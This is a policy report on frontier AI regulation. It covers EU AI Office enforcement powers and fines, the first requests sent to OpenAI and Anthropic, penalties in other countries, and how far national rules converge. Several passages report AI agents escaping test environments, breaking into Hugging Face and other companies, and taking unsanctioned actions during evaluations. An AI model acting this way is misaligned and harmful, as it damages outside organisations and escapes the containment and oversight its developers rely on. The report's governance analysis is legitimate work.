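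Audits, like test results, go out of date. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose checking different things on different schedules. Auditors might examine a company's management once or twice a year, review major releases and serious incidents when they happen, and use software to monitor the model's everyday behaviour. They would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse once those conditions were no longer met.

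Illinois's yearly audit suits the slowest part of this scheme. But frontier developers now release several models a year, so an auditor who looked only at last year's paperwork could approve a company without reviewing its newest and riskiest model.

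## Who enforces the rules, and what have they done so far?

An auditor can report that a developer broke its promises, but only a regulator, a court or a customer can impose a penalty. The EU can impose the largest fines on frontier developers, but as of 6 December 2026 it had only asked questions in its first case, which concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. China has removed thousands of AI products, mostly for reasons that have little to do with frontier risks. In the United States, much of the pressure on developers comes from older laws and government contracts.

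### What can the AI Office do?

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The rules began to apply in August 2025, but its enforcement powers only took effect on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini.

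Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers, each stronger than the last:

1. The office can request documents and information, such as a company's model reports.
2. If the documents are not enough, or the Act's Scientific Panel of outside experts warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can tell the company to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

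The office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". A company can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

The second power goes well beyond what OpenAI and Anthropic have given their outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request as much access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it as the company's employees have. Officials can also make the company switch off logging so that it can't see what they are testing. The Commission decides how much access an evaluation requires.

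The same regulation lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. The case must be urgent, for example because of a risk of serious damage to health, and the Commission must have initial evidence that the company broke the Act. The EU can stop a release, as the US government did in June, but under published conditions.

A fine takes longer because the Commission first has to send the company its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply and let it see the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

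### How large could a fine be?

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, and even a laboratory with no sales could be fined up to that amount.

OpenAI's maximum fine would be about $393 million, based on its reported 2025 revenue of about $13.1 billion. A decision in 2027 would presumably use its much higher 2026 revenue. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The actual fine could be far lower, because the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments under a code of practice.

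The same maximum applies to a company that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. Article 101 doesn't contain the lower limit of 1% that Christoph gives for these failures. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". If the maximum for these failures were lower, a company with something to hide might prefer a small fine for silence to a large one for the breach.

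### What did the Digital Omnibus change?

The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules and expanded the AI Office's supervisory role. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the office alone supervises most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise certain sensitive systems, including those for the courts and critical infrastructure, and most apps that a company builds on somebody else's model.

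*EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (Pearce, 2026) compares the office's new powers over these systems to those of European competition regulators. Officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal its rooms, with help from the police if necessary. But they can do this only in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so inspecting a sales office in Dublin would probably reveal little about how a model escaped from a test.

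The office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate or comply. For OpenAI, that would be about $1.8 million a day, based on its 2025 revenue. These daily penalties apply to AI systems. Article 101, which covers the models underneath, mentions periodic payments but sets no amount. A company that refused to let officials examine its chatbot could therefore face daily penalties, while one that refused access to the model might face only a single fine, though potentially a much larger one.

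The Omnibus also bans AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

### The first case

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, prepared their documents and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents such providers and had found the office "very cooperative" until then.

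The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which is slightly misleading. They went to providers of models, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request about a model. The "simple request" that the Omnibus created, which a company may decline to answer, is for AI systems.

On 9 October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel about the first requests. They had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin five days later, Virkkunen said they also covered external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

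Virkkunen did not name any companies. Euronews reported the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's break-ins because the office considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or a second round. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October and says the Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU.

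Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's exemption for testing rules out a case. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry as saying the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there.

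The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why officials want to act, but it also shows the weakness of their position, because governments regulate dangerous laboratories before anything escapes and the Commission says it would step in only afterwards. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg of another possible argument, that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research. This argument would address the cause of the incidents, but it seems even harder to reconcile with an exemption for research.

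Timing is also a problem, because the Hugging Face attack happened in July, before the AI Office could fine anyone. The companies' duties already applied, but OpenAI could argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found failures that continued after 2 August.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had therefore not found that either company broke the law, and had not fined either of them.

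A fine could be years away, judging by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which Christoph considers the closest precedent. The Commission opened its first case under that law, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. At the same speed, a case opened against OpenAI now would end in December 2028, long after the model involved had become obsolete.

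### Who enforces the rules elsewhere?

The table gives the main penalties under the other laws on frontier models, chatbots and marking.

| Law | Enforcer | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 942 (marking) | Attorney General; city and county lawyers | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney General | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
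| South Korea AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| China's Interim Measures | Cyberspace Administration of China and other regulators | Warning, order to correct, suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
| India's intermediary rules | Government and courts | Loss of legal protection for what users post |

Developers' duties in New York and Illinois start in 2027 or later, so neither state has anything to enforce yet. South Korea's law is in force, but the government promised companies a grace period of at least a year before any fines.

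In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards required by the safety framework OpenAI had written. OpenAI said it had complied, and the dispute was mainly about how to interpret the framework. The group could publish its complaint but had no right to take it to court.

China reports much larger enforcement numbers. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. By June it said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content and penalised about 3,700 accounts. Its targets included services that had skipped the filing procedure and apps that digitally undress people. The products outnumber the 2,200 services and applications that had completed filing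 or registration by October 2026, so many of the offenders were probably small apps that had never applied.

These figures show that the CAC can remove products quickly. They are weaker evidence that it removes the right ones, because the CAC compiles the figures itself and they don't include the number of mistaken decisions.

India relies on short deadlines for removing content. Since February 2026, platforms have had three hours to remove unlawful content after a court or government order, down from 36. For intimate images posted without consent, they have two hours from the victim's complaint. A platform that fails to act can lose its protection from lawsuits over its users' posts, which could cost a large company more than a fixed fine. Quick removal helps victims of deepfakes, but three hours leaves little time to check whether an order is lawful, and deleting a legitimate video is safer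 for a platform than defending it.

### Lawsuits, investors and contracts

By mid-October, a legal nonprofit had sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in. The suit alleges that OpenAI's agents violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny.

The case has at least two difficulties. The computer crime law lets owners of computers or data sue if they suffer damage or loss, so the nonprofit may have to explain why it, rather than Hugging Face, is suing. The law also punishes people who break in "knowingly", and a court may be unwilling to treat a model's intentions as the company's. If the suit succeeds, it would make developers liable for their agents' break-ins without any new AI law.

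The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is also using its existing powers. On 30 September, CBS News and ABC News reported that the FTC had confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Axios reported that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that exaggerates how safely it works could face FTC action even where no law sets a safety standard.

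Securities law works in a similar way for companies that sell shares to the public. Investors can sue for their losses if a filing like Anthropic's on AI-accelerated research contains a false or misleading statement that matters to them. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a strong reason to be accurate about its risks, often stronger than a $1 million penalty. But securities law protects shareholders, and a risk that falls mainly on outsiders might never affect the share price enough for anyone to sue.

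Government customers can act fastest, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The contract in dispute was worth up to $200 million, while California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. But a government can also use its contracts to punish a company for legal conduct.

### Do enforcers have enough skilled people?

The AI Office probably doesn't have enough staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as smaller still. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus includes a promise of "adequate resources" for the office but no number, and it also adds ChatGPT and similar products to the office's work.

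National authorities may have the same problem. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) warns that enforcement will depend on member states properly designating their authorities and giving them enough resources.

A small team can still achieve a lot if it has good access, as METR did at Anthropic. The European Commission, however, sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. The Commission has since gained the power to fine companies that refuse access.

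The office can also draw on outside experts. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and the Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on models escaping control. According to Euronews, panel members warned that many incidents may go unreported and that safety practices at leading laboratories are inadequate.

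Conflicts of interest could make it hard for the Commission to appoint some of these experts as evaluators. Before appointing anyone, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. Panel member Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. People who have done this kind of work are the best qualified to evaluate a frontier model, and many learned how by working with the companies.

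Even a well-staffed office would face political pressure. In July the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. The Commission might therefore prefer to settle its first AI cases through binding commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic could promise better containment and outside checks, and the Commission would avoid a trade dispute and a court ruling on whether the AI Act covers tests.

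## How far have the rules of different governments converged?

Governments now regulate many of the same subjects, and some ask for the same kinds of documents, but they almost never accept one another's results. For example, the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission are both asking OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but neither has to accept the other's findings.

### Three degrees of convergence

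Two governments' rules can converge to different degrees:

- Shared subject: both have rules or official programmes on the same matter, such as marking AI images.
- Shared evidence: both accept the same kind of document or test, so a company can reuse much of its work.
- Recognition: one accepts the other's result, so the company goes through only one check.

The table gives the highest degree of convergence each government has reached with at least one of the other five. The scores are judgements, and the American ones combine federal programmes with state laws. A dash means little or nothing specific to AI, though general laws may still apply.

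| Requirement | US | EU | China | UK | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Evidence | Evidence | Subject | Subject | – | – |
| Pre-release review | Evidence | Subject | Subject | Evidence | – | – |
| Human control | Evidence | Evidence | Subject | Subject | Subject | Subject |
| Provenance | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | – | Evidence | Subject |
| Sovereignty | Subject | Subject | Subject | – | – | Subject |
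| Assurance | Evidence | Evidence | Subject | Evidence | Subject | Subject |

None of the six has reached mutual recognition. Provenance has converged the most, because the EU, China, India and California all ask generators to put metadata in their files, although the formats differ. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* also finds that the EU, the US and China have converged most clearly on labelling. Security and human control score well in the US and the EU mainly because a safety framework can cover both.

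The scores don't reflect legal force or differences in who has to comply. For example, a company whose model falls between the EU's computation threshold and California's higher one must provide the EU with a full set of documents but has no obligations to California.

### One model, three launches

Suppose a Californian company with revenue of $2 billion a year trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and launches it in March 2027 as a chatbot that can also make images. The model crosses the EU's computation threshold when its training is 5% complete. The company knows this in advance, so it may have to notify the Commission before training starts. California requires no such notice, and China has no computation threshold.

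The Chinese launch is the least realistic part of the example, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there.

| What the company prepares | United States | EU | China | What it can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publishes it, with redactions | Sends it to the AI Office in full | Not part of the filing | One document for the US and EU, if it covers the EU's longer list of risks |
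| Tests for dangerous abilities | Publishes summaries; may volunteer for a government review | Reports methods, results and samples | Not part of the filing | The company's own tests, in the US and EU; classified results stay in the US |
| Test of the chatbot's answers | No fixed test | No fixed test | At least 2,000 questions on 31 risks | Almost nothing |
| Checks on training data | Not part of SB 53 | Publishes a summary of the data | Samples every source for illegal content | The list of sources, but not the checks |
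| Marks on images | Hidden disclosure; visible one on request | Signed metadata and a watermark | Visible label, and metadata in the national format | The European marks probably satisfy California; China's are extra |

Most of the work carries over between the United States and Europe. The European file is more demanding, so the company could write that first and then cut it down for publication in California. But California can fine a large developer for breaking a framework the developer wrote itself, so a promise the company adds for the AI Office could become enforceable in California too. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework. A cautious lawyer might keep two separate documents, which would mean repeating some of the work.

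Very little carries over to China. The company might need a different version of the model, since one that discusses separatism freely could fail the Chinese test. China's rules also set no deadline for the review, so the company could not promise Chinese customers a launch date.

### Could one government accept another's test?

The EU's AI Act lets a foreign assessment body do the work of a European notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard (SpringLex, *Article 39 Conformity assessment bodies of third countries*, 2024). *Recital 127* (European Commission) connects this to the EU's commitments under a World Trade Organization agreement on technical barriers to trade. The EU does not appear to have concluded a recognition agreement for AI with any country. If it concluded one with Korea, a Korean maker of medical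 devices might benefit, but a frontier developer would gain little because notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models.

American states offer one-way recognition by letting developers meet incident-reporting requirements through an equivalent federal rule. According to GovBuddy's copy of California's statute, *SB 53*, a developer that declares it will do this may not have to report to the state at all, but breaking the federal rule then also breaks state law.

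The federal government has not offered to accept California's reports in return.

Partnership on AI wants governments to recognise each other's audits and tests, but complains that new initiatives lack "clear pathways" towards doing so. Governments could realistically start by sharing test results and drawing their own conclusions from them. For example, the AI Office could read AISI's test of whether a model helps people make pathogens and still decide for itself whether the risk was acceptable. The AI Office would need to know how AISI ran the test, and the developer would have to let AISI pass on the details.

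### Why are the rules growing alike?

The clearest evidence is of US states copying each other's rules. New York's RAISE Act has "nearly identical text" to California's SB 53, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the definitions deciding who must comply are materially the same in California, New York and Illinois. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect" in which California passed a version that companies could live with and other legislators then moved towards it.

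Ideas spread between the US and the EU more through people than through texts. CSIS notes that Yoshua Bengio supported California's failed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for another part of the Code and co-wrote the California report behind SB 53. Mostly the same companies commented on all the drafts. CSIS therefore rejects the idea of a "Brussels effect", in which the EU exports its rules through the size of its market. It adds that the first influential document was American, President Biden's 2023 executive order.

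Regulated companies therefore helped shape the rules they would later have to follow, but they have not supported only weak ones. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and that law includes the compulsory audit that California and New York left out.

Companies can also spread a rule by following it everywhere. For this reason, Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) compares these laws with the EU's privacy law, which many companies chose to follow worldwide instead of running separate systems.

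The comparison with privacy law may not hold for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives an argument on each side. One is that privacy law forced companies to rebuild their data systems, whereas an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and provide more documentation in Europe. The other is that the EU's Code requires safeguards in the model itself, and making a different model for each market is expensive. Both are plausible because they concern different duties. Users in Brazil will probably get a safeguard trained into the model, but Brazilian officials probably won't get the report explaining it to the AI Office.

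International standards have had less effect so far. California's statute requires officials to consider international standards when they recommend changes to its thresholds, and requires large developers to explain how their frameworks use those standards. A company can show the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to customers in many countries. But Fattahi (2026), in *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*, calls this only "partial convergence", since a voluntary certificate cannot replace compliance with the law.

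Government testers have converged further. Their network, founded in 2024, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China and India are not members. The network completed its first guide to good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members can agree on how to measure a dangerous ability, but most cannot do much about what they find. Schwab and colleagues counted eleven jurisdictions outside the US and China with an evaluation body, and only the EU's AI Office had the power to act on a result.

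Alarm after incidents is harder to assess. In July 2026, AISI reported 19 cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned actions during ten evaluation runs (Schwab and colleagues), and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar cases of their own. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Washington finished its testing framework only weeks after agents had broken into companies. But the June order had already set the deadline, so the break-ins cannot explain the timing. Mythos, whose hacking ability prompted that order, is a better example.

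Governments also responded differently to the same alarm. The United States used export controls and voluntary tests, the EU sent requests for information, and China promised new standards. They still had no joint investigation or common form for reporting incidents.

### Rivalry, secrecy and domestic suppliers

Governments can share aims and still have good reason not to cooperate. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds the same main aims in every jurisdiction it studied, including preventing harm, promoting innovation and protecting national security, though the priorities differ. CERRE argues that the US government has moved closer to China's approach by seeking influence over the whole AI industry, mainly to beat China. Two governments that each want control over AI to beat the other are unlikely to accept each other's tests.

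Secrecy makes it hard even for allies to rely on each other's tests. A British or European official can't rely on the NSA's benchmark without knowing what it measures, and the United States still hasn't published its framework. China publishes its pass marks, so in this respect foreigners can assess its test more easily than the American one.

Rules on sovereignty look alike but divide markets. If the United States, the EU and China each required sensitive services to use a domestic supplier, their laws would be identical, but no company could satisfy all three. Copying a foreign rule saves companies work for most other requirements, but copying this one shuts out foreign suppliers.

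Europe's interest in such rules is growing. After a conference in Dublin in June 2026, Casovan (2026) wrote in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that policymakers' attention seemed to have "fully pivoted" from the AI Act to sovereignty. Most AI purchasing rules did not yet reflect this shift. Schwab and colleagues found no purchasing condition that favoured domestic suppliers in their sample of twenty jurisdictions, although the EU's proposed cloud law would restrict foreign-controlled suppliers at its higher levels.

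### Why do comparative studies disagree?

Several studies find fragmentation where others find agreement. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) reports that the United States, the EU and China all talk about "AI safety" but govern fundamentally different things.

Fattahi says that multinationals "cannot build unified compliance programmes". *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) covers eight jurisdictions, including all six in the table above, and describes a different model of regulation in almost every one.

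| Study | What it compares | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Six US state bills, the EU's Code and two voluntary frameworks | Agreement on how to govern, disagreement on which models and risks |
| GW Regulatory Studies Center | State laws, a federal draft and the EU's AI Act | The US is moving towards an EU-like regime |
| Schwab and colleagues | 382 provisions in twenty jurisdictions, excluding the US and China | Similar form, very different legal force |
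| *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* | AI policy language in the US, EU and China | Shared vocabulary, incompatible regimes |
| Fattahi | Rules facing companies that work in many countries | Fragmentation, likely to increase through 2027 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. CSIS compared nine frameworks, none of them Chinese. Six came from American states that were openly borrowing from one another, and one was a proposal by Anthropic, so some agreement was to be expected. Fattahi looks at businesses of all kinds, including those that use AI for hiring, where national rules differ much more than they do for frontier developers.

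The studies also measure different things. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied address at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. That is convergence if measured by subject, but only 22% of the provisions are binding, and outside the EU no developer in the sample has a binding duty to report a serious AI incident. Legal force can also be a misleading measure. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey".

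Some findings are out of date. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (April 2026) contrasts the EU, which checks AI systems as products before sale, with the United States, which acts against bad conduct afterwards. But two months later the US government delayed the launch of GPT-5.6. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's comparison may be premature, because it relies partly on a discussion draft that Congress has not passed. The center also concedes that general-purpose models do not fit the product-safety template on which its comparison depends.

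### What happens once the weights are public?

Differences between countries' rules matter most for open-weight models, because a model that a developer publishes under one country's rules is soon available in every other country. The developer can still write a framework and test the model before release, but afterwards it has no more control over the copies than it would over stolen weights.

Many open-weight models also fall below the American thresholds. CSIS describes several attempts to include small, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose reported cost of $6 million probably leaves out much of the earlier research:

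- An early version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computation. Legislators dropped this, perhaps because developers could find other ways to make small models powerful.
- A Michigan bill would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computation, if its developer had also spent over $100 million on models in the previous 12 months.
- CSIS itself recommends that American legislators consider a power like the EU's to designate smaller models individually.

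Designation is the most flexible of these because it does not depend on predicting how the next small model will be made. But all three set duties for developers, and none helps with copies that are already public. CSIS says the newer state bills omit the shutdown requirement in California's failed SB 1047, and even that requirement could not have shut down copies on other people's computers.

Two other approaches work better after release. One is to regulate whoever offers the model as a service. In China, a company that builds a public chatbot on an open-weight model still needs a filing or registration. Banks, hospitals and government offices can face similar duties when they use such a model. This approach doesn't cover people who run the model privately, who are the most likely to cause deliberate harm.

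The other approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, as Chinese guidance has proposed for weapons. Users cannot switch this protection off, though a skilled user could train the missing knowledge back in. Filtering also removes some material that is useful to doctors and security researchers.

### What do the differences cost?

Little is known about what frontier developers spend on compliance. The best official evidence comes from the European Parliament and Council, which admitted that delays in standards and in national authorities' preparations made the burden of the high-risk rules "heavier than expected". This evidence concerns companies selling products such as hiring software, but it suggests that uncertainty can cost as much as the rules themselves. According to Schwab and colleagues, uncertainty raises costs because companies without clear guidance build their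 own compliance systems for each country, and those systems are expensive to merge later.

Each new American state law that copies earlier ones seems to add little compliance work. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois, apart from the audit. This estimate is fairly convincing because a law firm that sells compliance advice has little reason to play down the work. Illinois will also charge large developers a share of its administrative costs.

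The audit itself should be affordable. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate-assurance audit to cost roughly $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that needs one. Staff time and delayed launches could cost more, but there are no good public figures for either.

The clearest cases of products withheld from a region are the export controls on Fable 5, the privacy orders against DeepSeek, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions not to serve China. These have little to do with safety paperwork. There is no equally clear case of a frontier developer withholding a model because of SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice, though companies do not always explain why a product reaches one region late.
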